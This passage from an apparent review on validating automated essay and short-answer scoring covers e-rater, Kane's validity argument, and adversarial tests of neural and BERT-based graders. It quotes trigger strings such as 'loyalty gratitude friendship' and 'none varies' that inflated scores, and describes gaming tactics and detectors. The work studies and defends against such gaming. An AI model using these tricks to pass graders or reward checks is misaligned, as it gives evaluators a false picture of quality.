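One solution is to compare both kinds of score with evidence from outside the test. Powers and colleagues did this for the GRE. Prospective graduate students from 26 colleges and universities each wrote two test essays. They also reported their course grades and supplied two pieces of writing from their undergraduate courses, which trained essay readers graded. The main results cover about 900 students who had written one issue essay and one argument essay. The table shows how strongly the test scores correlated with three of the outside measures.

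| Source of the test score | Coursework, graded by trained readers | Same coursework, professors' grades | Average grade in courses with a lot of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reader | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Two human readers | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| E-rater | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| One human reader and e-rater | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Two human readers and e-rater | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

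All of these correlations are modest, partly because two pieces of coursework are a rough guide to how well someone writes. The grades for a student's two pieces correlated at only 0.40. But that affects every row, and in the first column e-rater still did worse than a single reader. Adding e-rater to one reader raised the correlation by 0.02, while adding a second reader raised it by 0.07.

The first column may exaggerate the human advantage, though. Trained essay readers graded both the coursework and the test, so both sets of scores may reflect shared habits that had little to do with good writing. When the standard is the professors' grades for the same pieces, a single reader is barely ahead of e-rater, at 0.13 against 0.12. Those grades are imperfect too, since professors in different courses look for different things.

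High scores from e-rater were also a weaker sign of good coursework than high scores from people. Of the students whose tests human readers scored highest, 69% had submitted a typical piece of coursework that earned a 5 or 6 out of 6, compared with 29% of those e-rater scored highest. These groups had only about 38 and 20 students, so the difference could be partly luck. Powers and colleagues also had only 101 to 149 essays per question for training e-rater, which normally needed at least 250, so it might have done better with more training essays.

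Outside evidence can also favour the machine, as the short-answer test did in the heart study. But that study tested knowledge of particular facts, while the GRE essays were meant to show how well someone writes and argues.

### Kane's validity argument

Michael Kane's approach to validity makes it easier to see what each kind of evidence supports. Kane divides the reasoning from an answer to a decision into links, each of which is a claim that needs its own evidence. For a GRE essay, the links are:

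1. **Scoring:** the score reflects the quality of this essay.
2. **Generalisation:** the student would get a similar score on another topic, on another day or from another rater.
3. **Extrapolation:** students who write well on the test also write well in their courses.
4. **Decision:** universities make better and fair admissions decisions when they use the score.

Each link needs its own evidence. Human-machine agreement is evidence for the first only to the extent that the human scores are sound. Attali and Burstein provide evidence for the second. They compared essays that the same pupils wrote on different topics and found e-rater's scores more consistent than human scores. That is an advantage, but a scorer based on length might also be consistent if some pupils always write more than others. The coursework study tests the third link.

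Computer scoring does not lower the requirements a test must meet. Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025), in *Technology-Based Assessment*, quote the American testing profession's *Standards*, which apply the same criteria for validity, reliability and fairness to technology-based tests as to traditional ones.

### The Williamson criteria

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, turned similar ideas into guidelines for high-stakes tests. They ask developers to examine five things:

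- whether the program's capabilities suit the purpose of the test
- how well its scores agree with human scores
- how its scores relate to independent measures
- whether the results hold across different tasks and versions of the test
- how its use affects test-takers, including particular groups

ETS set numerical thresholds for some of these. A program's kappa or correlation with human scores had to be at least 0.70, the level at which its scores account for about half of the variation in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49). Its agreement with human raters could be at most 0.10 below the raters' agreement with each other. Its average score had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. The limit for particular groups was stricter, at 0.10, because large gaps in opposite directions for different groups can cancel out in the overall average.

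The 2012 results show why the first two thresholds work better together. On question 8, the raters' kappa with each other was 0.61, so a program could meet the second threshold with a kappa of 0.51. The median program met that threshold on all nine scores but missed the 0.70 minimum on two. Individual programs often did worse. Perelman counts 28 of their 81 kappas below 0.70.

A scorer based on length might meet all three numerical thresholds on some tests. It would still fail the first of the five criteria, because a writing test is not meant to measure length. No agreement statistic would reveal this failure, so someone has to examine what the program measures and decide whether it fits the purpose of the test. Agreement statistics are still in regular use. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024), on scoring the state's school tests, includes exact agreement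 and quadratic weighted kappa among its measures.

### A validity argument for a reference-matching check

Kane's links apply equally well to AI. Suppose a company wants to offer a language model as a mathematics tutor. It gives the model 500 school problems and uses a program to compare each final answer with an answer key. The program finds that 82% of the answers match.

| Link | Claim | Evidence needed |
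|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Answers that match the key are correct, and the others are wrong | Experts' verdicts on samples of accepted and rejected answers, and on the key itself |
| Generalisation | The model would get about 82% on other problems of this kind | Results on new and reworded problems and on repeated runs, with a margin of error |
| Extrapolation | Models that solve more of these problems are better at helping pupils with mathematics | Teachers' ratings of real tutoring sessions with several models, compared with the models' scores |
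| Decision | Offering this tutor to pupils does more good than harm | A trial comparing pupils who have the tutor with pupils who don't, including those who struggle most |

For the scoring link, the experts need to review accepted and rejected answers separately. If the check never accepts a wrong answer but rejects one correct answer in ten, the model's true accuracy is 0.82 ÷ 0.9, or about 91%. For generalisation, a result of 82% on 500 problems has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way from chance alone. The model may also do worse on new problems if these 500 were in its training data.

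Extrapolation is probably the weakest link. The check covers only final answers, while a tutor has to find a pupil's mistake and explain it. If the company later uses the same check as a reward in training, it will also need new evidence for the scoring link, because training may produce kinds of answers that the experts never saw.

### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

Researchers who evaluate language models have started to ask for this kind of evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review benchmarks, examining what each claimed to measure and how. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Perelman had criticised the same omission in the 2012 contest. Many of the benchmarks reviewed tried to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, that researchers define differently. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers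 define what they want to measure and keep unrelated skills, such as following a required format, from affecting the score.

A review of this kind can show that benchmark developers did not report evidence of validity, but not that their benchmarks are invalid. A set of arithmetic problems may measure arithmetic well even if its developers never mention validity.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that how much evidence a benchmark needs depends on the claim it is used to support. A high score on a mathematics benchmark may be enough to show that a model can solve problems like those on mathematics tests. To claim that the model has a general ability to reason, researchers would also need to show that it reasons well on quite different tasks. In Kane's terms, the broader claim requires much more extrapolation.

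Researchers can also look for capabilities by analysing which benchmark scores rise and fall together across many models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, from 2026, warns that a "capability" found this way may largely reflect the size of the models. Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so two benchmarks can rank models very similarly without measuring the same ability.

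## Essay scorers built on neural networks and language models

E-rater's developers chose in advance what the program would count. More recent scorers often use neural networks, which learn from graded essays what patterns in the text predict the scores. These scorers might avoid e-rater's weaknesses if those came from its hand-picked features. But if the weaknesses came from fitting a program to human scores, neural networks should have them too, perhaps in forms that are harder to spot.

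Most neural scorers are trained on graded essays but don't compare a new essay with any of them, so they are not reference-matching checks. One exception is the memory network, which stores some graded essays for each score level and uses them to score new ones.

### Spoiled essays

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, spoiled 2,600 answers from the 2012 scoring contest data. They added song lyrics, political speeches, Wikipedia sentences or repeats of the pupil's own sentences. They also deleted sentences, shuffled them, broke the grammar, or swapped in synonyms that didn't fit. These changes affected up to a quarter of an answer. In another test, they replaced the whole answer with nonsense from the BABEL generator.

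They ran the tests on five scorers. The table shows the scores for BABEL's essays, averaged over the eight contest questions. A score of 0% is the lowest possible mark and 100% is the highest.

| Scorer | Design | Average score for BABEL essays |
|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | Neural network with a measure of coherence | 34% |
| LSTM-MoT | Neural network that reads the essay in sequence | 45% |
| EASE | Hand-picked features | 65% |
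| Memory network | Neural network that uses stored graded essays | 81% |
| Two-stage scorer | Embeddings from BERT, an early language model, plus hand-picked features | 92% |

Kabra and colleagues write that almost all the scorers gave these essays at least 60% of the score range, but only three of the five did so on average. Still, none of the five came close to the correct mark, which was zero.

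The memory network's result is the most relevant to reference matching. This scorer compares each submission with real essays, and it gave BABEL 81%, although one might expect the comparison to expose text that resembles none of them. If it weights each stored essay by how similar it is to the submission relative to the others, as one version of the Intelligent Essay Assessor did, it will produce a grade even when none of them is close.

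The scorers differed widely on the partly spoiled answers. EASE gave about four in five of them a higher score than the original. The memory network raised the scores of about half and lowered most of the others, while SkipFlow's scores barely changed. LSTM-MoT did best, with scores rising for only 8.6% of answers when the researchers added text.

That is a good result, but every change in the suite was meant to make the answer worse, so a scorer that marked down anything unusual would also do well. Testing for false rejections would also require changes that preserve an answer's quality, such as a faithful rewording.

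In a test that added false statements to answers, EASE and the memory network raised the scores of about half the answers. Most scorers gave slightly more credit when the added statements were true, although the true and false statements were both irrelevant to the question. When Kabra and colleagues asked 200 people to judge some of the altered answers, 80% marked down the ones with false statements and 89% marked down the ones with irrelevant true ones. People seem to have objected more to the irrelevance than to the falsehood. McGee's essay on the Depression is a cleaner test of whether a scorer detects errors, because its facts were reversed but it stayed on topic.

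### Scores that move too little or too much

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, looked for the cause of such results. They call a scorer overstable if large changes in content barely affect the score, and oversensitive if tiny changes affect it a lot. They tested SkipFlow, the memory network and their own simple BERT scorer on 100 essays for each contest question.

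They first worked out how much each word contributed to a score, using a method called integrated gradients. It starts from an empty input, moves gradually towards the full essay, and adds up each word's effect on the score along the way:

credit for word i = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) ÷ ∂x(i) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

F is the scorer, x is the essay in numerical form, and b is the empty input. If an empty essay scores zero, the credits for all the words add up to the essay's score. Suppose a scorer gives two points for "freedom" and one more if "speech" also appears. An essay with both words scores 3, and the method credits "freedom" with 2.5 and "speech" with 0.5 because it splits the shared point equally.

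Singla and colleagues then deleted words, starting with those that had the least credit. After they removed a quarter of the words, the BERT scorer's agreement with human raters was still at least 95% of what it had been. In an earlier paper, *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), Parekh, Singla and colleagues found that SkipFlow needed only about 31% of an essay's words to come within a point of its original score, while the memory network needed about 51%.

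These figures overstate the problem, because the researchers chose words they knew had little effect. Deleting 40% of the words this way changed the memory network's scores by less than 1%, whereas deleting a similar number in the earlier test suite had lowered them by 20%.

Shuffling is better evidence, since nobody picks which words to keep. When Singla and colleagues put the sentences in random order, scores changed by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for the BERT scorer, and about half of the changes were increases. Shuffling individual words had similar effects. In one example, they kept only the 40% of words with the most credit and scrambled them, and the three scores, out of 30, went from 25 to 26, from 16 to 15 and from 4 to 5.

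The scorers were therefore treating an essay largely as a collection of words, much as latent semantic analysis does. But BERT's embeddings reflect word order, so the scorers could have used it. They may not have done so because pupils rarely scramble their sentences, so vocabulary alone predicts the human scores almost as well as vocabulary and word order together.

E-rater appeared to reward rare words, but these scorers did not. "Legerdemain" and "propinquity", which are typical of BABEL, received negative credit, while "celebration" and "demonstration" received positive credit. Perelman's explanation of BABEL's success with e-rater therefore doesn't apply to them.

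To test for oversensitivity, the researchers searched for short strings of words that would shift the score of any essay. The search began with "the" repeated several times and kept swapping in the words expected to shift the score most. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one question raised SkipFlow's score for every essay, by an average of half the scoring range. On the five questions for which Singla and colleagues give figures, the best three-word strings raised the scores of between 41% and 100% of essays, depending on the question and the scorer. Two expert raters said that essays with such strings should lose a little credit.

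The words in these strings were often rare and had appeared mainly in essays with a particular score. "Homesickness", for instance, was associated with the top score on one question. The networks had learned a crude measure of resemblance to good essays, which gave credit for a word from those essays wherever it appeared. E-rater's resemblance features also give credit for shared words, but they compare an essay's whole vocabulary, so three extra words would usually matter much less.

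This also explains how one scorer can have both faults. If a few words determine most of the score, changing the other words has little effect, but adding one of those few has a large effect.

A test-taker could not easily run this search, because it requires access to the scorer's internal workings. But about 80% of the strings also worked on other questions, so one leaked string could help many test-takers.

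### Detecting altered essays

The two-stage scorer that gave BABEL 92% had been designed to resist two other tricks: shuffled essays and essays that answered a different question. Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning*, trained parts of it to give both kinds zero. When they mixed such essays into the test data, the scorer's quadratic weighted kappa with the correct marks was 0.71, compared with 0.16 and 0.06 for versions without the added parts.

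Singla and colleagues built separate detectors for suspicious essays without changing the scorers. One looks for trigger strings, whose words receive about three times as much credit as ordinary words. Its average accuracy was 94.3%, but half of the test essays contained a trigger, unlike in a real exam. On a question about library censorship, the published figures imply that it caught 99% of the altered essays and wrongly flagged about 19% of the others. At those rates, if 100 out of 10,000 candidates used a trigger, it would catch 99 of them but also flag nearly 1,900 candidates who had not used one.

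Another detector uses GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how surprising an essay's wording is. The researchers trained it only on normal essays, so it needed no examples of cheating. On the three questions they report, it caught every BABEL essay, at least 98% of shuffled essays and 80% to 83% of essays with substituted words. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal essays.

In a small pilot at a language testing company, three experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool the scorer the company was using. The detectors caught about 92% of attempts that used nonsense, repetition or trigger words. They caught only about half of the attempts that used bad grammar or copied part of the question, both of which honest candidates also do.

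*Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (Das, Vadi and Yadav, 2024) describes a program that measures how far an essay's embedding is from those of the training essays on the same question, and gives the essay a zero if the distance is too great. On the contest data, it detected BABEL essays and repeated sentences almost perfectly. It did less well on essays with inserted speeches, catching 75% of them, and only 75% of its flags were correct. The researchers did not test it on good essays that take an unusual approach, which a check like this is most likely to reject by mistake.

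### State tests without a human reader

Detectors matter most when no person would otherwise read the essay. Singla and colleagues cite Ohio, where a computer alone scores most essays on state tests. They also relay complaints about Utah's system, which reportedly gave students lower scores when they used relevant keywords and higher scores when they added unrelated text.

The complaint about unrelated text is plausible, given how the scorers in the test suite behaved, but it doesn't show how many pupils received the wrong score. Complaints are also more likely to reveal scores that are too low than scores that are too high, because pupils have no reason to question a score that is better than they deserve. Singla and colleagues propose that states use detectors to choose which essays people should read, but people would still need to read a random sample to find the errors that the detectors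 miss.

### Large language models as scorers

The neural scorers described so far learned from hundreds or thousands of graded essays. A large language model can score an essay from written instructions alone, such as a description of what each score means. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at ETS point out in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) that such a score has no explicit connection to human ratings unless the developer has trained the model on them. Developers can put graded examples in the instructions, but they usually include no more than three. Most of these scores therefore depend little or not at all on how closely an essay resembles reference essays.

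Agreement with human raters varies widely. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies that appeared up to August 2025 and found kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. Many were below 0.70, the minimum that ETS set for e-rater. Within one study, the values ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the essays. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, so the low values are weak evidence about current models. The variation is still a reason to check agreement for each new combination of model, instructions and essays. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) states in its full title that this agreement "is specific to model, prompt and institution".

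In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five open-weight models, none of them trained for essay scoring, on 24,728 essays by American pupils. The best was Llama 3.1 70B, with a kappa of 0.60 when the instructions included the full scoring guide. It did slightly better than the much larger Llama 3.1 405B (0.59) and far better than GPT-OSS 120B (0.30). Stronger models exist, but schools can run these on their own computers.

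The study also compared how closely human and machine scores followed essay length. On the American essays, length correlated with human scores at 0.71 and with Llama 3.1 70B's scores at 0.47. Kucia and colleagues conclude that the model was less likely to mistake length for quality, but the gap doesn't show this, because random error in the model's scores would also lower the correlation. The kappa implies that the model's scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.6. Human scores with enough random error added to produce that correlation would still correlate with length at about 0.43 (0.71 × 0.6), which is no higher than the observed 0.47. On two sets of essays by learners of English, the model's scores followed length about as closely as the human scores in one set (0.39 against 0.37) and more closely in the other (0.33 against 0.18).

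Adding text to an answer and checking whether the score changes is more informative. Walsh and Ivan, who work for the testing company Acuity Insights, did this with a scorer based on GPT-5-series models. Students read about a difficult situation, such as a conflict between two friends leading a group project, and wrote how they would handle it. The language model checks the answer for particular behaviours, such as proposing a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression fitted to human ratings converts the results into a score from 1 to 5.

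| Text added to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| A copy of the whole answer | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| A summary of the situation | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful, non-judgemental approach | 3.28 |

Repetition, which had worked so well on e-rater in 2001, lowered the score. Newer technology alone does not explain the change, since Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier neural scorer that added almost a full point for repetition on a six-point scale. Padding had no effect, and the scorer heavily penalised answers to the wrong question. The stock sentence raised scores slightly and narrowed their spread, which suggests that weak answers gained the most.

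This is encouraging evidence, but the answers averaged only 54 words, and the company was testing its own product. The scores also barely changed when the researchers altered up to 30% of the characters at random. That is desirable on a test where spelling isn't supposed to count, but would be a serious fault on a test of writing. Walsh and Ivan did not try reversing what an answer said while keeping its vocabulary, so their results don't show whether the scorer would have detected McGee's changes.

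### Learners of English

Kucia and colleagues found that language models often gave much lower grammar scores than people did. On one set of essays by learners of English, Llama 3.1 70B's grammar scores averaged 1.04 points below the human scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for cohesion, meaning how well the essay holds together, were only 0.12 points lower. The instructions didn't mention that the writers were learners, and the researchers suspect that the model graded them by native-speaker standards.

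They recommend measuring this kind of bias on a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for it. Five essays were often enough to detect the bias, although estimating its size accurately would take more. A single correction also works only if the model's scores are equally harsh for everyone. If the model takes a point off learners and nothing off native speakers, adding half a point to every score leaves the gap unchanged. Unlike ETS's work on e-rater, the study did not compare groups of writers taking the same test, so it doesn't establish that such a gap exists, and a testing programme with many learners would need to check.

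### Essays written by AI

Proxies for quality are less reliable when the essays are written by AI. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) compared e-rater's scores with human scores on essays by models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and found that e-rater tended to score them higher than humans did. The study attributes this to the essays' combination of nearly faultless language and shallow content. Language models can produce such essays even when nobody is trying to fool the scorer.

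An automated scorer can judge the quality of an AI-written essay correctly and still mislead people about the student's writing ability. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) rated applicants' essays with a language model whose scores were calibrated against the judgements of five admissions officers. Measured quality rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, especially among international applicants and in the years when AI use was greatest. The essays may well have been better even if the applicants' own writing had not improved. In Kane's terms, the scoring can be valid when the extrapolation from the essay to the student is not.

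## Short answers graded against a model answer

Short-answer grading is the educational task closest to checking an AI output against a reference. A science teacher asks how pupils separated salt from water, and the model answer is "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt." A pupil writes, "The water dried up and left the salt." The grader has to decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing. The example comes from *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013), which reports on a public contest for programs that make this judgement.

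These answers are usually a phrase to a few sentences long and, unlike essays, which can also earn marks for structure and fluency, they are graded only on whether their content is right. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* that a grader asking what pandas eat should accept "Pendas are eating bambboo". Resemblance to graded essays was only a small part of e-rater's score, whereas comparison with the model answer can decide a short answer's entire grade.

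### From model answer to grade

The usual method has four steps:

1. A teacher writes the question and one or more reference answers.
2. The program converts the reference and the student's answer into a form it can compare, such as sets of words or embeddings. Some newer graders feed both texts into one neural network.
3. The program measures how well the two agree. If there are several references, it can keep the best match, since a student needs to give only one of the right answers.
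4. A pass mark, or a classifier trained on answers that people have graded, turns the result into a grade.

Some programs compare a new answer with graded student answers, including wrong ones, and give it the grade of the most similar one. Others learn from graded answers which words go with high marks. These learned scorers don't check answers against a reference, although some of the best-known experiments on gaming automated scoring used them.

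Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish an answer that leaves out half of the reference from one that contains all of it and adds something. Dzikovska and colleagues therefore treated grading as an entailment problem, in which the task is to decide whether someone who read the student's answer would conclude that the reference is true. They counted the question as part of the student's answer, because students often don't repeat information from the question.

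### New answers, new questions and new subjects

Nine teams entered the main contest. One of its two collections, SciEntsBank, had about 10,000 answers to 197 science questions. The organisers tested the programs on new answers to questions from the training data, new questions in the same subjects, and subjects that were not in the training data.

The table shows results for the simplest version of the task, labelling each answer correct or incorrect. The scores are F1 averages. For each label, F1 combines precision (how many of the answers given that label deserved it) and recall (how many of the answers that deserved the label received it), both measured as shares. A perfect grader scores 1.

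| Program | New answers | New questions | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeT | 0.768 | 0.579 | 0.670 |
| ETS, second entry | 0.762 | 0.602 | 0.543 |
| SoftCardinality | 0.715 | 0.737 | 0.705 |
| Median | 0.705 | 0.629 | 0.666 |
| Word overlap alone | 0.617 | 0.630 | 0.650 |

The best score fell only slightly across the three tests, from 0.768 to 0.737 and then 0.705, but no single program had the best score on all three. CoMeT and ETS's second entry did best when they had seen other students' answers to the same questions, but did worse than simple word overlap on new questions. SoftCardinality, whose developers stressed text similarity, did about equally well on all three tests. This is probably because comparing an answer with its reference works for any question, while knowing what students tend to write helps only with the questions they answered.

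The harder version had five labels, including separate ones for partly correct, contradictory and irrelevant answers. The best score fell from 0.625 on new answers to 0.492 on new questions and 0.471 on new subjects. Recognising that an answer is incomplete or contradicts the reference seems to depend more on having seen examples.

These results are weaker evidence about novel correct answers than they seem. The organisers picked the "new" answers at random, so most were probably worded much like the ones in the training data. They also removed questions with several unrelated correct answers, such as those asking for any one example. Correct answers to these questions are the most likely to look nothing like the reference. F1 combines false acceptances and false rejections in one number.

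A smaller trial came close to the reference-matching step that Page had planned in the 1960s. It divided each reference answer into pairs of linked terms, and the program had to decide whether the student had expressed each link. For example, one pair from the rule that a part of a plant containing seeds is the fruit was "contains" and "seeds". Only one team took part, and its best entry scored between 0.73 and 0.80, with the highest score on new subjects. The organisers had left out every link that a student contradicted, so the trial doesn't show whether the method would catch a reversed statement.

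### Correct answers that graders reject

In *Fooling it*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020) counted false rejections separately. They used their own copy of a BERT-based grader that compares each answer with a reference. Its developers had reported that it outperformed human graders. Filighera and her colleagues gave students on a course at the Technical University of Darmstadt a week to find answers that the grader misjudged. The students could see only the grader's verdicts, and they said what they thought the right verdict was.

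| Type of answer | Submitted | Accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 262 | 130 (50%) |
| Incorrect | 328 | 44 (13%) |
| Contradicts the reference | 29 | 10 (34%) |

The grader rejected half of the correct answers. One question asked why a seed's root grows first, and the reference answer was that the root can then take up water for the plant. The grader rejected one student's answer, "Because the seed needs liquid", but accepted "Because Chewbacca eats plant water", which has more words in common with the reference. Of the 14 students who commented, eight complained that the grader rejected valid answers and six that it relied on keywords.

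The students were looking for the grader's mistakes, so the 50% can't be used to estimate how often it would be wrong in an ordinary class. Some of their verdicts are also debatable. A strict teacher, for example, might want the answer about liquid to mention the root. But the students had no reason to prefer one kind of mistake over the other, and they found far more false rejections than false acceptances. The researchers had also noticed that the grader leaned towards "incorrect" on the original SciEntsBank answers.

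### Does adding references help?

Adding more reference answers raises the scores of correct answers that are worded differently from the first reference, but it can also raise the scores of wrong answers. Suppose a teacher who asks why ice floats adds a second reference, "Freezing spreads the molecules apart, so a given volume weighs less." A student who writes that sentence now scores 1.00 on word overlap instead of 0.09. But a student who writes the same sentence with the wrong ending, "weighs more," goes from 0.00 to 0.91.

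If a program scores each answer by its best match among the references and keeps the same pass mark, adding a reference can never lower a score. It can only turn rejections into acceptances, whether or not the answers deserve it. Paraphrases of the existing reference help students who word the same idea differently, but they do little for a student with a different correct idea, because someone has to think of that idea before adding it as a reference.

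It is hard to say how much this helps in practice, because researchers usually report overall accuracy or F1 rather than false rejections. The evidence for collecting graded student answers is better. *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades* describes a method in which a teacher grades a few answers and a program scores the rest using embedding similarity, and reports that the method's errors were smaller than those of the best neural networks trained for the task. As with graded essays, the collection can include typical mistakes as well as good work.

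### Padding, trigger phrases and random letters

In 2014, two ETS researchers proposed a way to measure how easily students could game a scoring program. The work appeared as Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, and in the patent that defined score lift. For a whole set of tricks, the patent takes the largest average gain that any combination produces:

susceptibility = maximum over all combinations c of (1 ÷ N) × Σ [Score(c(Rᵢ)) − Score(Rᵢ)]

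Rᵢ is one of N real answers, and c(Rᵢ) is the same answer after the program applies combination c. In the padding tests by Higgins and colleagues, this figure exceeded one point on four of ten questions for the weakest engine.

Ding and colleagues say that Higgins and Heilman's targets were publicly available programs from a short-answer contest, part of the same Automated Student Assessment Prize as the essay contest. The short-answer contest also had ten questions. If the patent uses the same numbering, all four vulnerable questions were marked from 0 to 2, so padding gained more than half the available marks. The patent doesn't describe how the engines worked, so it is unclear whether resemblance to a model answer contributed to the gain.

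Another attack targeted a grader that did have the reference answer. In *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020) searched for short phrases that would make the BERT-based grader accept wrong answers. They used answers about electricity and the same kind of search that found trigger strings for the neural essay scorers, then tested the best phrases on SciEntsBank.

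| Wrong answers from | Accepted without a phrase | Accepted with the best phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions | 12% | 21% |
| New questions | 27% | 38% |
| New subjects | 22% | 37% |

The most effective phrases were "none varies", "none would" and "none elsewhere". They have nothing to do with minerals or seeds, so they can't have worked by making an answer more like its reference. The grader had apparently learned to treat certain words as signs of a correct answer, much as the neural essay scorers had. Giving a neural network a reference answer therefore doesn't guarantee that it grades only by comparing the two answers.

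On a second copy of the grader, the phrase "nowhere changes" raised the acceptance rate for incorrect answers to new questions from 27% to 50%. Filighera and colleagues concluded that students could pass an exam with a 50% pass mark without answering anything correctly. That is possible but overstated. The grader already accepted 27% of these answers without the phrase, and many of the answers that passed only because of such phrases showed a vague familiarity with the topic, so a student who knew nothing would probably do worse.

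A person can also easily spot a strange phrase at the start of every answer. In a later experiment, the same group inserted adjectives and adverbs at natural points in wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of graders based on the language models BERT and T5 by 10 to 22 percentage points. People found the altered answers less natural but were not significantly more likely to suspect cheating.

Ding and colleagues generated 25,000 answers that no teacher would accept. Some were random letters or words, some were lists of nouns from the topic, and others were correct answers with the words shuffled. They used these to test two programs that had learned from graded answers and used no reference answer.

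An older type of program, which looked for short runs of letters and words, gave zero to about 77% of the nonsense on average. A neural network gave zero to only 53%, even though it agreed more closely with human graders on real answers (a kappa of 0.77 against 0.67). On one chemistry question, the older program gave some credit to more than 90% of the random strings of letters. It gave full marks to "nswvtnvakgxpm" because pairs of letters such as "ns" and "kg" were common in good answers. Programs use fragments like these to recognise misspelled words.

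The most effective fixes therefore risk rejecting answers from students who can't spell. When the older program stopped using single words and letter fragments, it rejected most of the nonsense but agreed less with human graders on real answers. Adding shuffled answers, marked as wrong, to the training data gave a better balance. A separate filter that flagged answers made up almost entirely of non-words also flagged 3.6% of real answers.

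### Defending a medical exam

In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a much purer case of matching. ACTA, a program for grading medical exams, finds the human-graded answer most similar to a new one and gives the new answer the same grade if the similarity is above a set threshold. The study used 36,735 answers to 71 questions from an exam taken by medical students in the United States and Canada. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis.

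ACTA scored an F1 of 0.98 on real answers, which is strong evidence that matching works when the right answer is a short medical term and the program has hundreds of graded answers per question. The researchers then simulated students who didn't know the diagnosis and instead copied words from the case description, submitted a summary of it, or listed several diagnoses including the right one. All of these answers should fail under the exam's rules.

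To defend ACTA, the researchers added simulated answers, marked as wrong, to its training data. In one experiment they included all three strategies. In another they left out the strategy they were testing, to see whether the defence would work against a strategy ACTA had not been trained on. They also tried GPT-4 as a grader, on 100 answers of each kind. The table shows how many of the simulated answers each grader accepted.

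| Strategy | ACTA, no defence | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the case | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Several diagnoses | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

A list that includes the right diagnosis will resemble a stored answer consisting of that diagnosis, but listing was not always worthwhile. A student who had narrowed the answer to two diagnoses would have a 50% chance of being right by picking one at random, but listing both would succeed only 43.5% of the time. With three candidates, listing would be better. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, lists succeeded 57% of the time, which is better than choosing between two diagnoses at random. After training, listing was never worthwhile.

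The defence probably works because a dishonest answer can now match a stored dishonest answer more closely than a correct one. The defence worked well on unseen summaries and lists, but not on copied words, where the acceptance rate rose slightly. Combining ACTA with four other models lowered that rate to 4.0%. F1 on real answers stayed at about 0.98, so the defence didn't cause many new false rejections. It could still have harmed a few students who worded their answers unusually, and the researchers warn that defences must not penalise non-native speakers.

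GPT-4 rejected nearly all the lists but accepted more of the copied words than ACTA did. In some of those cases it seems to have worked out the diagnosis from the case description and then credited the student with it. These results are from prompts that included only the question and the student's answer, because GPT-4 did better overall with those than with prompts that also included correct answers.

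GPT-4 graded 93 of 100 real answers correctly. The published rates imply that it accepted two wrong answers and rejected five correct ones, about 7% of all the correct answers. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues found that it sometimes rejected answers over small misspellings or slightly different details. GPT-4 is an old model, and 100 answers are too few for a precise estimate, but the example shows that a grader can reject correct answers even when it has no reference answer to compare them with.

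### Language models with a model solution

Newer language models can grade longer answers against a reference solution about as well as people do. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models grade a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken by writing programs. For each question, the models received a reference solution, a scoring guide and the student's work. Two people had graded every exam independently, and their totals differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average.

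The best model, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human totals by 1.64 points. As with the summed ratings in the 2012 contest, this comparison favours the model, but the model was still more accurate than a human grader in a further test that allowed for this. On a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, the best model's error was again smaller than the gap between human graders.

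Habibullah and colleagues also removed the reference solution from the instructions. Without it, the cheaper Gemini Flash-Lite went from marking 1.78 points too low on average to 3.30 points too high. The reference had evidently helped it detect mistakes. But removing the reference reduced the average error of an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, by 3.12 points. With the reference, this model had marked 7.35 points too low on average, and the researchers suggest that it was following the reference too closely.

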